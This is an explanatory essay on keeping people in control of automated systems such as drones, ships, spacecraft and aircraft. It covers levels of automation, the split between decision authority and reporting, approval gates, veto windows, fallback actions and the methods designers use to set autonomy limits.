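# Keeping the human in the loop: limits on what machines may decide, and the duty to report their decisions

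## A limit on what the machine may decide, and a duty to report

Drones, ships and trading programs now make many decisions that people used to make. Designers who want a person to stay in charge of such a system can impose two requirements on it. An *autonomy limit* is the most independence they allow the machine in making a given kind of decision. A *reporting duty* requires the machine to tell a person about its decisions without being asked.

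Suppose an operator sends a drone to photograph a damaged bridge. The drone may adjust its speed and height, but it may not leave the route the operator approved. Halfway there it meets a headwind, and its software calculates that the battery will not last the trip home. The software works out a shorter route over a village and shows it to the operator with the wind reading, the battery forecast and a prompt to approve or reject the change.

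The limit stops the drone from crossing the village until someone who may know more about the village agrees. The operator learns from the report that there is a decision to make, and roughly why. In the meantime, the operator can give some attention to other work, since anything beyond the drone's authority will appear on the screen.

The message on that screen gives the drone's *decision status*, meaning what it has decided, is considering, is waiting for or cannot do, and on what grounds. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), a paper on people who supervise several drones at once, lists questions for designers of such messages: when a person would need the drone to explain itself, what the explanation should contain (the current task, the goal, the rationale), and when it might lead the person to overrule the drone. The person can overrule it with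 a direct command or by lowering its autonomy for the rest of the flight, so a report may lead to a tighter limit on what the drone may decide.

### Supervisory control

Both requirements come from machines that people operated from a distance. Around 1945 Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, built mechanical arms that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Closed-circuit television later let the operator sit much further away, but over very long distances the signals arrive late. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so a person on Earth steering an arm there would feel it touch a rock well after it had begun to push.

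Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, tells this history in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. By 1965, laboratory experiments had shown that delay made remote control difficult, and the same problem then appeared on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. Operators could cope by making a small move, waiting for the result and moving again. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan described a better method, in which the person sends goals and a computer at the far end does the fast steering with its own sensors. This also helped on jobs that had no delay but needed quicker reactions than a distant person has.

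Engineers call this arrangement *supervisory control*, by analogy with a human supervisor and a human subordinate. In Sheridan's definition, the supervisor sends goals, constraints, plans and orders, and receives reports of accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, plus raw sensor data on request. The constraints are an early form of the autonomy limit, and the reports are an early form of the reporting duty. The definition also separates information sent routinely from information sent only on request, a distinction that reappears in the best-known scale of automation.

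### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten *levels of automation*, from a person deciding everything to a computer deciding everything. They were writing about the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the scale as guidance for design. Most people know the scale in the shorter form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table below rewords that form and splits each level into two parts.

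| Level | What the computer may do | What the person learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Lay out the options | All of them |
| 3 | Narrow the options down | A shortlist |
| 4 | Pick out one option | One suggestion |
| 5 | Carry out its suggestion once the person approves | The suggestion, before the action |
| 6 | Carry it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | The intended action, before it happens |
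| 7 | Act on its own | What it did, always |
| 8 | Act on its own | What it did, if the person asks |
| 9 | Act on its own | What it did, if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Act on its own, ignoring the person | Nothing |

At level 5, the drone's detour appears on the screen, and the drone does not take it until the operator agrees. This is an *approval gate*. At level 6, the same detour appears with a countdown, called a *veto window*, and the drone turns when the countdown ends unless the operator has objected. The operator sees the same route at the same moment in both cases, but silence blocks the detour at level 5 and allows it at level 6. This is a real transfer of authority, because an operator who is busy with another drone has in effect approved the detour.

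At level 7 the drone turns and then sends the operator a message. The operator can no longer prevent the turn, and this is the last level at which authority shifts to the machine. At level 8 the drone has the same authority, but the operator finds out about the turn only by asking. At level 9 the software also chooses which turns to report. An empty screen at level 7 means that the drone has done nothing new (if the radio works), but at level 9 it may mean only that the software withheld the news.

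Level 10 is harder to interpret, because "ignoring the human" could mean that the computer tells the person nothing, or that it also disregards whatever the person does. *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a set of training slides from The Aerospace Corporation, an American space research organisation, paraphrases the scale so that the computer selects and takes the action at all four top levels. At level 10, it also decides whether the person should receive any information at all. If that reading is right, levels 7 to 10 differ only in how the computer reports to the person.

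So the scale combines two things, authority and reporting, in one number. Moving a system from level 7 to level 8 gives the machine no new power, yet it raises the number by as much as moving from 5 to 6, which does. Some systems that could easily be built have no level on the scale, such as a drone that asks for approval without giving a reason, or one that announces every turn a minute ahead but accepts no veto.

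Shipping rules have inherited the mixture. An appendix to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reprints several scales for crewless ships. In the British industry's code, a "delegated" ship declares its intention and acts if nobody objects in time, a "monitored" ship acts and reports, and an "autonomous" ship acts without notifying anyone. At both of the top two degrees of automation in a table from the certification agency Bureau Veritas, the system gathers and analyses the information, holds the authority to decide and starts the action. The ship always informs a person at the lower of these degrees, but does so only in an emergency at the higher one.

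### Authority and reporting as separate choices

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, separated limits on authority from the duty to report more clearly, describing delegation as a ladder. On the top rung, "full", the supervisor hands over a task and need not hear about it again. The next rung, "inform", grants the same authority but adds a duty to tell the supervisor what the subordinate decided and did. Further down, the supervisor may override the work in progress ("override"), must approve the plan first ("approval"), or receives only a recommendation ("recommend") or a critique of their own plan ("monitor"). On the bottom rung, nothing is delegated.

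Once authority and reporting are two choices, four combinations are possible, and all of them occur in ordinary life.

| | Weak reporting | Strong reporting |
|---|---|---|
| **Low authority** | A computer asks permission to "make changes" and does not list them | A navigation app offers a detour, shows the traffic jam and the minutes saved, and waits for a tap |
| **High authority** | An e-mail filter deletes suspected spam without notice | A bank's software blocks a card payment and at once texts the customer the shop and the amount |

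If a machine has a limit but doesn't report, the person overseeing it lacks the information to make decisions. The computer's owner in the top left cell has the final say but nothing to base it on. The consequences can be more serious with the drone. If it reaches the edge of its authority and circles there, waiting for an approval that nobody knows it needs, its battery will run flat even though it has obeyed the limit. The operator also can't check that the drone is obeying the limit, because the screen is empty whether the drone has kept to its route or left it ten minutes ago.

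If a machine must report its decisions but nothing limits what it may decide, the person supervising it can only watch. Miller noticed this about the "inform" rung. A supervisor who cannot override anything may as well hear about the work when it is over, so "report" might be a better name for it. How useful the report is depends largely on whether anybody can undo the damage. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of flash crashes, in which trading algorithms lost billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers can often repair that harm afterwards if they have adequate logs of the trades, but logs cannot restore a drone that has flown into a power line.

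It is sometimes right to give a machine high authority and require little reporting. An airbag goes off without consulting or warning the driver, who would have no time to use a warning. For such devices, Shneiderman asks for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use, so people do their checking before and after the event. His example of the same combination going wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The pilots, unlike the driver, could have used information about the system. But the designers believed MCAS could not fail and left it out of the user manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual control.

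Shneiderman's own framework also replaces the single line with two axes, but his are how much the computer does and how much control the person has. He argues that designers wrongly thought they had to trade one for the other, and that more automation in a surgical robot, for instance, can give the surgeon finer control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and uses it to sort failures into over-automation and over-control. Human control in this sense requires something from both columns of the ten-level table, because a surgeon has to see what the robot is doing and be able to stop it.

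Designers can adjust a system's reporting while it runs without changing what it may decide. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) lets a decision aid vary how much raw or processed information it shows its user. The aim is to keep the user's trust in line with the aid's reliability, so that the user does not accept a faulty decision.

The limit on what a machine may decide and its duty to report are separate choices, but they can depend on each other. A right of veto is useful only if the machine reports before it acts and leaves the person time to read the report. Even then, Miller warned, the person may intervene too late or make the system unstable.

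### The four stages of a decision

"The machine decides" is a rough description, because a decision has parts. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues divided the process into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that designers can automate each part to a different level. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had used a similar division with three parts, treating gathering and integrating information as one.

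The drone over the bridge is highly automated in the two early stages, where it reads the wind and forecasts the battery on its own. It also does most of the choosing, since it offers only one route. Only the last stage needs a person's approval. An operator who approves the detour therefore relies on a good deal of work that the limit doesn't cover, and if the wind sensor is faulty, the approval rests on a false forecast. Decision status therefore has to include the grounds for the choice as well as the choice itself. Similarly, the person formally makes every decision at levels 2 to 4, but at level 3 never sees the options that the computer dropped.

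Miller thought four stages were still too coarse and preferred to set authority task by task. In his example, a drone flies past a target and photographs it. The supervisor might insist on approving how the drone takes off, leave the flight to the target entirely to the machine, let the machine only make a recommendation about the photograph, and ask for a report on the final step.

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) has a similar split within a single level. At its level 3, ground software deals with faults and risks without human approval, but it must submit plans for the whole mission. At level 4, it carries out those plans too, and reports its actions and the results. A spacecraft may therefore have no single degree of autonomy, and a limit on its autonomy has to specify the kind of decision it applies to.

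### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons and AI tend to use just three terms. A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot act until they approve, *on the loop* if they can watch the machine and stop it, and *out of the loop* if neither is true. Level 5 of the scale puts a person in the loop, level 6 puts them on it, and levels 8 to 10 leave them out. Level 7 is harder to classify, because the operator who reads that the drone has turned is out of the loop for that turn, but if they can still order the drone back, it seems fair to say that they are on the loop for the flight as a whole.

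The American Bureau of Shipping, whose scale the National Academies also reprint, draws the lines differently and groups levels 6 and 7 under the heading "human in the loop". A ship can therefore change course automatically, report it afterwards and still be described as having a human in the loop. A buyer who sees the phrase in a specification would do well to ask what the system does if nobody responds.

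The three phrases also describe authority but not reporting. Two people can be out of the loop even if one receives a full account of every action and the other receives nothing. The term *out-of-the-loop problem* refers to something else, the loss of awareness and skill in people who only watch a machine work. It can affect even someone who holds a veto and is, on paper, on the loop.

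## How the limit is set

A designer who wants a person to stay in charge of a drone has to decide where the drone's authority ends. That limit should depend on more than what the software can do, because a machine's abilities are a poor guide to how well a person will cope with the remaining work. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) describes the prevailing view among engineers as automating whatever the software can do and leaving the rest to the operator, and notes that some engineers regard the human as a mere disturbance in the system.

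### An upper and a lower bound

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a procedure for choosing a level of automation that first considers its effects on the operator. The designer picks one of the four stages of a decision, from gathering information to carrying out an action, proposes a level of automation for that stage, and works out how it would affect the operator. It may change the operator's mental workload, reduce *situation awareness* (the operator's grasp of what is going on), encourage complacency about a machine that is usually right, or erode skills that the operator no longer practises.

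If the proposed level of automation passes, the designer checks it against the machine's reliability, the cost of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the system fits in with the equipment around it. If it fails any test, the designer proposes another level and starts again. The result is a range, from the least automation that gives the person enough help to the most that still passes every test.

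Suppose a designer applies this to the drone that runs short of battery, and that its operator has three other drones in the air. At level 3 the software would offer a shortlist of routes, which the operator has no time to compare, so the lower bound is level 4, a single suggestion. At level 7 the drone would turn first and report afterwards. With four drones doing this, the operator would soon lose track of where they all were, so only levels 4 to 6 remain. The designer then considers the harm an error could do. Some routes cross villages, where a crash could kill somebody, and at level 6 the drone would fly such a route whenever the operator was too busy to object. That lowers the upper bound to level 5, the approval gate. Over open fields the designer might reasonably leave the upper bound at level 6.

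For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high automation of gathering and analysing information, provided that the system proved reliable. They recommended high automation of choosing and acting only where the risk was low. In risky situations, the computer should at most suggest one option. A person who reviews a faulty analysis before acting on it may notice the error, for instance because the forecast on the screen doesn't match the view from the window. If the machine carries out its own decisions, nobody has that chance to catch a mistake. Controllers who make the choices themselves also have to keep up with the traffic, so they are better prepared if the computer fails.

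The condition about reliability matters because the protection works only if the person has another way to spot the error. If the software filters an aircraft off the display, the controller has nothing to check the display against.

The procedure lists the criteria a designer should consider but gives no way to weigh them against each other, such as a lighter workload against reduced situation awareness. Two competent teams could weigh them differently and set different limits for the same machine.

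### NASA's scores for trust and cost

In 2003 Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, tried to turn such judgements into scores in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*. They were working on flight-management software for the Orbital Space Plane, a planned crewed vehicle. They had searched the literature up to 2002 for a standard way to choose a level of autonomy during design and found none. Most of the work they read aimed for complete autonomy.

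Apollo's designers left most decisions to flight controllers on the ground because computers were slow and President Kennedy's deadline was close. The Space Shuttle's designers did much the same because any change would have cost too much. The new vehicle could not simply copy this approach, because some launch decisions must be made within a fraction of a second and NASA also wanted to be able to send the vehicle up empty to rescue a crew.

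The team broke the software's work into 137 functions and sorted them into four types borrowed from the American military strategist John Boyd: *observe*, *orient*, *decide* and *act*. The types correspond closely to the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Each type has its own scale of eight levels. On the scale for acting, at level 3 the computer needs a person's approval, at level 4 it gives the person a fixed time to veto, and at level 6 it acts and a person can override it afterwards. At level 8 it allows no interaction.

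The scale for deciding mixes authority with reporting even more clearly than the older ten-level scale does. From level 5 to level 8, the computer always ranks the options by itself, and only what the person is shown changes. The person sees all the results and the reasons for them at level 5, a reduced set with reasons at level 6, a reduced set without reasons at level 7, and nothing at level 8.

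People who know the system place a function on the scale by filling in a 35-question questionnaire. The team modelled it on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. Their first version combined all the answers into one number, which they came to see as a serious flaw. Astronauts may not trust a function even if it is cheap and useful, and a function that everybody trusts may not be worth the cost of automating. The team therefore split the questionnaire into two parts, each with its own result.

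The first half yields a *trust limit*. It covers, among other things, how likely it is that a situation will arise that the designers did not foresee, and whether a person who overrides the computer could find a better answer. One question is how far a person has to guess what the computer "really meant". In the team's example, sensor data show that an engine will shut down in 20 seconds, and the software picks Morón in Spain as the emergency landing site without allowing for the thrust the engine will still deliver or the secondary engines that will then ignite. An experienced controller allows for both and knows that Zaragoza is the better site. Twenty seconds later, the software switches to Zaragoza. A function that needs such interpretation gets a lower trust limit.

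Unfamiliar output also lowers the limit, so in this method a machine that reports poorly can lose some of its authority. An earlier tool reduced a landing site's prospects to a single number to be compared with 1. Controllers were used to judging by velocity and never came to trust the tool.

The second half yields a *cost/benefit limit*, based on the lines of code and testing the function needs, the time available to perform it, its importance for the crew's safety, and how much tedious work automating it would spare people. The designer takes the lower of the two limits. If that is the trust limit, the team can try to raise it with test projects and training. If it is the cost/benefit limit, they can look for a cheaper design. To stop people from steering towards the answer they want, the team worded some questions so that "high" favours autonomy and others so that "low" does.

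The scores for a pad abort, an emergency escape while the rocket is still on the launch pad, look like this:

| Function | Type | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for a pad abort | Observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Evaluate the need for one | Orient | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decide on one | Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Execute it | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

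The computer gets the most freedom in carrying out a drastic action and the least in watching the instruments, which is nearly the reverse of what Parasuraman and colleagues recommended. Part of the explanation is surely time, since a crew on a burning rocket can't wait for a discussion. But the low score for monitoring seems to come from the scoring method. Of the 30 observing functions in the full table, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, whether they involve the status of a landing site or the supply of propellant. This looks more like the effect of a ceiling in the formula than the result of 29 separate judgements.

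The same ceiling spoils one of the paper's conclusions. Proud and colleagues report that deciding functions tend to be the least autonomous in each phase of flight. Averages of the lower limits in their table show otherwise:

| Phase | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 4.00 | 5.27 | 4.88 | 5.51 |
| Ascent | 4.00 | 5.73 | 5.67 | 5.91 |
| Orbit | 4.00 | 4.51 | 3.97 | none |
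| Entry | 3.96 | 4.75 | 4.12 | 4.92 |

Observing functions score lowest in every phase except orbit, where deciding functions score slightly lower. If the observing functions are excluded, the conclusion holds in every phase, though only narrowly during ascent.

The team had not yet calibrated the formula, so a score of 5 on the questionnaire did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale. They used the scores to rank functions instead. They were also concerned about personal bias and suggested averaging the answers of several people with different backgrounds.

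The table does show clearly which limit applied. During ascent, trust was the lower limit for 21 of the 23 functions. In orbit, where people usually have time to think, the balance of cost and benefit was the lower limit for 23 of 33. More testing and training might therefore justify more automation of the ascent, but in orbit they would mostly be wasted unless the software also became cheaper or more useful.

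NASA still had to decide how to divide decision-making authority between people and computers on its next crewed vehicle, the Crew Exploration Vehicle, which needed to be able to meet and dock with another craft automatically. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* (2009) treats this division as a main driver of cost, safety and mission success.

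### The same scale at sea

In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, adapted NASA's eight-level scale for naval fleets of uncrewed boats. They named each level and stated whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. Level 4 became "task delegation", in which the software proposes tasks for the boats and a person selects among them. Level 6 became "goal delegation", in which the person sets goals and the software generates tasks, starts the best one and reports it.

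They built an interface for each of these two levels and showed both to two experts in naval operations, in a scenario that moved from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts saw strengths in both, depending on the situation, and preferred neither overall. The team therefore designed a third version that combines the two levels and showed it to two more experts.

In the mixed version, the software gathers and interprets sensor data at level 6 and explains its interpretation, while the operator can still call up the unfiltered data. The software also ranks possible actions and gives reasons, and the operator can add another. In the last stage, the limit depends on the action. A boat may change course on its own to avoid another boat, and the operator learns of it afterwards. Safety-critical or escalatory actions go to the operator first, and planners can lock an action into this category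 before the mission so that nobody can switch it to automatic at sea.

The experts preferred different levels for different stages, which supports setting limits stage by stage. The support is thin, because it comes from four people judging interfaces for a design that van Tuijn and colleagues themselves call a concept. They also warn that mixing levels may cause operators to lose track of which actions need them.

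The category for critical actions has a worse problem. Van Tuijn and colleagues call it "human-approved execution" and class level 4 as human in the loop, but at that level the software also goes ahead when a visible countdown runs out. Level 4 is therefore a veto window, as it is on NASA's scale, where the approval gate is at level 3. An operator dealing with an acute threat elsewhere could "approve" an escalation by not looking at the screen. A navy that wants a person to agree to every such action would have to set the limit at level 3.

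### When asking a person pays

All these methods involve a trade-off that can be written as a rule. The rule below illustrates it with invented numbers. A machine proposes an action, and its designer must choose between letting it act and making it ask a person first.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the machine's proposal is wrong | 0.02 |
| h | Share of wrong proposals that the person catches | 0.6 |
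| f | Share of right proposals that the person wrongly rejects | 0.05 |
| Cw | Cost of carrying out a wrong proposal | 1,000 |
| Cr | Cost of rejecting a right one | 20 |
| D | Cost of the delay each time the machine asks | 5 |

If the machine acts without asking, its errors cost p·Cw per proposal on average. If it asks, the person misses some of the errors, which costs p·(1−h)·Cw, and turns down some good proposals, which costs (1−p)·f·Cr. The delay adds D every time. Subtracting one total from the other shows that asking is cheaper when

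p·h·Cw > (1−p)·f·Cr + D

The left side is the damage that the person prevents, and the right side is the loss from involving the person. With the numbers in the table, the left side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 + 5 = 5.98, so the machine should ask the person. If the loss from delay, D, is 15 instead of 5, the right side rises to 15.98 and the machine should act by itself. The two sides are equal when D is about 11.

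The rule can also set different limits for different kinds of decisions. Suppose the 1,000 applies to a mistake on a route over a village, while a mistake over open fields counts as only 100. The left side then falls to 1.2, so the drone should not consult the operator about routes over fields, even with the lower figure for delay.

Much depends on h, the share of errors the person catches. In the village case with D = 5, asking is no longer worthwhile once h falls below about 0.3. If an operator approves everything, h is zero, and the approval gate adds D each time without preventing any errors. Someone who reads only "Approve new route?" will catch few errors, so a designer who sets an approval gate assuming h is 0.6 is also assuming that the report is good enough for the operator to catch 60% of errors.

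The case for asking a human weakens as machines improve. If the drone's error rate drops from 2% to 1%, the two sides of the comparison are almost equal, at 6 and 5.99. If the rate drops slightly further, letting the drone decide becomes the better choice, as long as a mistake still does the same amount of harm.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values for the related choice of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They calculate these from each candidate's probability of missing a failure and of raising a false alarm, the benefits of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones, and the probability that a failure occurs.

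That last probability, of a failure, can determine whether the person or the machine should decide. Suppose a missed failure costs 1,000 and a false alarm 20. A person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while a machine misses 5% of failures but raises false alarms in 5% of normal cases. If one flight in a hundred has a failure, the person's errors cost about 2.2 per flight and the machine's about 1.5, so the machine should have the job. If one flight in a thousand has a failure, the costs are about 0.4 and 1.05, and the person is the better choice, because failures are now so rare that the machine's extra false alarms cost more than its fewer misses save.

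Sheridan and Parasuraman's basic question is whether the person or the machine is better at the task. The rule for when to ask a person depends on whether a second opinion is worth having. A person can be a worse detector than the machine and still be worth consulting, provided the benefit of the errors they catch outweighs the burden of consulting them. Both calculations treat a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as equal to a small certain loss of the same average size. Many people would not accept that for a weapon or a reactor, and Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

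In practice, p is harder to estimate. A manufacturer can count how often an autopilot strays from its altitude, but nobody has an error rate for situations that have not come up before. Cummings uses this uncertainty as the main guide to dividing work between people and machines. Routine skills, such as holding an aircraft steady, suit a machine as long as its sensors are reliable. Work that follows rules, such as planning a route, suits a person and a machine together, because the software computes faster but leaves out whatever its designers didn't think to include. People should make the judgements in unfamiliar conditions. Machines have taken on much more of the judgement since 2014, but uncertainty about how they will do in a new situation is still a reason to have them ask a person.

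Her main example is the airliner that lost both engines over New York in 2009. The captain decided to land on the Hudson River rather than try for an airport, and the Airbus's computers had no authority over that choice. They had a great deal of authority over how the aircraft glided. In such an emergency they trim it and work out the best gliding speed, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand, and one button seals the fuselage for the water.

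### Objections to a single number

That flight would be hard to place on a scale from one to ten, and critics of levels of automation think this is typical. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes and wants designers to aim high on both, especially for complex tasks that nobody understands well. The more standardised their surroundings become, the more completely machines can take over, as lifts did in their shafts.

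His framework also shows that designers sometimes need to limit the person, which the ten levels leave out. A pilot can't engage the reverse thrusters until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked while dangerously hot. These limits look like losses of human control on a scale that runs from human to machine, but hardly anyone would miss that control.

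The objection is convincing for whole systems, and the Hudson landing supports it, but it is weaker for a single decision. If the drone selects a route across the village and the operator opposes it, only one of those choices can be carried out, even in a model with a second axis.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels of automation to apply to a single decision. The heading of the original table restricts it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers shortened the three-page table and applied it to entire robots and teams.

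Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an order even for one step. A computer that only supplies options may have made the real decision if it filtered them first and the person has no other way to find out what they were, even though it appears to have less power than a computer that selects among options. They also note that autonomy depends on how the task is defined. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Some cars in a robot race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only semi-autonomous at the race.

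An alternative, *coactive design*, starts from what the person and the machine need from each other. The designer lists these needs for each step of the activity. To approve an action, a person needs the computer's reasoning and its confidence. To report usefully, the computer needs information about what to report, when, how and to whom. Some needs are hard constraints, and the work stops if they are not met. Others are soft, such as a remark that a task is running late.

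For the drone, one side of such a list would include the wind reading and the battery forecast. The other side would include the areas the operator wants it to avoid and some sign of whether the operator is free to answer. None of this follows from the statement that the drone works at level 5. But the list does not determine who makes the final decision about the village. A designer could sensibly use bounds to set the limit and a list of dependencies to decide what the drone should report.

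The bounding procedure works only if designers can predict how a given level of automation will affect people. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces. They also ask why their field keeps using a model whose predictive value they doubt. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, they were responding to the engineer David Kaber, whose critique opened a journal's special issue on the subject. Kaber would try to improve the levels before abandoning them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he calls for descriptions of how people respond to the various levels, on which more detailed design frameworks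 could be based.

Defenders of the levels concede much of this criticism. Cummings agrees that they are imperfect and shouldn't be used as rigid criteria, but she values them as a language engineers can use to compare and debate designs. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies to Kaber with a model that combines stage and level into a single "degree of automation". In this model, more automation helps while everything works but leaves the person less able to cope when the automation fails. Wickens argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. This is a weaker claim than saying that the levels can tell a designer what to build.

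The most practical defence of the procedure comes from Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), who used it in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* to design software that extracts information from the text of people's ideas. They wanted accurate results with little human effort, but the two aims conflicted. Of the approaches they reviewed, including coactive design, they found that only the framework of Parasuraman and colleagues gave designers clear guidance. They used the framework to plan several ways of dividing the work between person and computer, then compared the versions by measuring quality and effort. Johnson and colleagues had complained that levels leave a designer no option but to build one version, try it, build another and compare. Mackeprang and colleagues did more or less that, and found that the levels helped them choose which versions to build.

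## Approval, veto and automatic fallback

Once designers have decided which decisions a drone may make by itself, they need a mechanism to hold it to that limit during flight. An approval gate or veto window brings in a person each time a certain kind of decision comes up. An *operating envelope* sets fixed bounds on place, time, force or type of action, and the drone acts freely inside them.

### One detour under three mechanisms

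Suppose the drone over the bridge meets the headwind with 20 minutes of battery left, which is too little for the approved route home. The detour over the village would take 14 minutes. The drone could also land in an empty field nine minutes away and stay there until somebody collects it.

With an approval gate, the drone circles until the operator accepts the detour, rejects it or draws another route. After six minutes the drone can no longer take the detour, and after eleven it can no longer reach the field either. The request should therefore state the deadline and what happens if the operator misses it, for example that the drone will fly to the field if nobody answers within six minutes.

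The designer of a veto window has to choose how long the countdown lasts. The battery would allow several minutes. A 30-second countdown saves a little power but leaves a busy operator without most of the time needed to notice the message and look at the map.

Even a long window leaves the operator with a hard choice about when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods presented controllers, pilots and dispatchers with a future air traffic control system in which aircraft choose more of their own paths and the controller handles only the exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to fix the problem.

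With an operating envelope, the operator sets a corridor on the map, a maximum height and a latest landing time before take-off. If the village lies inside the corridor, the drone takes the detour at once. Otherwise, it cannot take the detour unless the designer has put an approval gate at the corridor's edge. Either way, the operator decided about the village before the flight, without knowing what the wind would be or whether the village would be holding a fair that day.

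| | Approval gate | Veto window | Operating envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The machine sends** | A proposal, its grounds and a deadline | An intended action, its grounds and a countdown | A report afterwards, or a warning near the edge |
| **The person can** | Accept, reject or change it | Stop it before the countdown ends | Redraw the bounds or recall the machine |
| **If nobody answers** | The action does not happen, and a fallback starts at the deadline | The action goes ahead | The machine carries on inside the bounds and starts a fallback at the edge |

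Designers can combine these mechanisms. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell simulated four drones attacking air defences. In the most automated version, each drone had an envelope within which it could fire: only at its assigned target, when already armed, and during a set time slot. A box also appeared on the screen up to 30 seconds before the shot so that the operator could veto it.

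### When nobody answers

An operator may be silent because they are busy or because the radio link has failed. A drone can distinguish the two if the ground station sends an automatic signal every few seconds, but it can't get an instruction in either case. Somebody therefore has to choose in advance a *fallback*, the action the machine takes when it reaches its limit and no person answers. The usual options are to stop, hold, continue or hand over control, and each can be dangerous in some situations.

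Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing, even when it seems the most cautious fallback. In 1972 an express train caught fire in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, and the crew stopped it there, as the rules required. Thirty people died. The railway later changed its rules so that a burning train would keep going until it had left the tunnel.

Holding uses time and fuel. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, an overloaded operator tried to supervise all four drones at once, and one drone circled at a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed that it had stopped carrying out the plan. He missed six targets, while another operator who concentrated on two drones at a time missed three.

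Letting a process continue by default is dangerous when it ends in something irreversible. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, simulated a conveyor belt on which each part reaches a diverter 400 milliseconds after passing a camera. If no decision has arrived by then, the part goes through. With delays of up to 380 milliseconds, an inspection program that knew the true state of every part cost 0.03 per part, in the simulator's units. From 400 milliseconds on, its decisions were just as good but came too late, so every defective part went through and the cost rose to 7.52.

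The American Patriot missile system used a similar default with much higher stakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training on a very complex system, so their failure to veto a shot within 15 seconds was weak evidence that they agreed with it.

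An automatic system can hand a person a problem that has already become too hard. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost an engine off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, but the crew could hardly tell from their instruments how much. When they switched it off, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered it. The crew chose to take over, but they would have faced the same problem if the autopilot had disconnected at its limit. Researchers have also studied this fallback in cars. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite a review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take back control.

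No fallback is safe throughout a mission, so designers often need a sequence of them. The drone could circle for six minutes and then fly to the field, landing where it is only if the battery drains faster than forecast. Each step has to end while the next is still possible, because if the drone circled for twelve minutes, it could no longer reach the field.

### Who may raise the limit

A limit that suits a routine flight may be too strict in an emergency, so somebody may need to relax it during operation. Lowering a machine's authority is rarely controversial, but raising it is riskier, especially if the machine does so itself, because a limit does little to constrain software that can lift it whenever it calculates a need.

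British researchers worked on this problem for fighter pilots, who can black out in tight turns or lose their sense of which way is up. The second danger, *spatial disorientation*, accounted for about a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000, and for 60 deaths, according to *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* by Taylor, Brown and Dickson. Since the late 1980s, researchers had discussed a "safety net" that would fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered. Pilots gave the idea guarded support, but it was hard to win acceptance for a computer that would override them.

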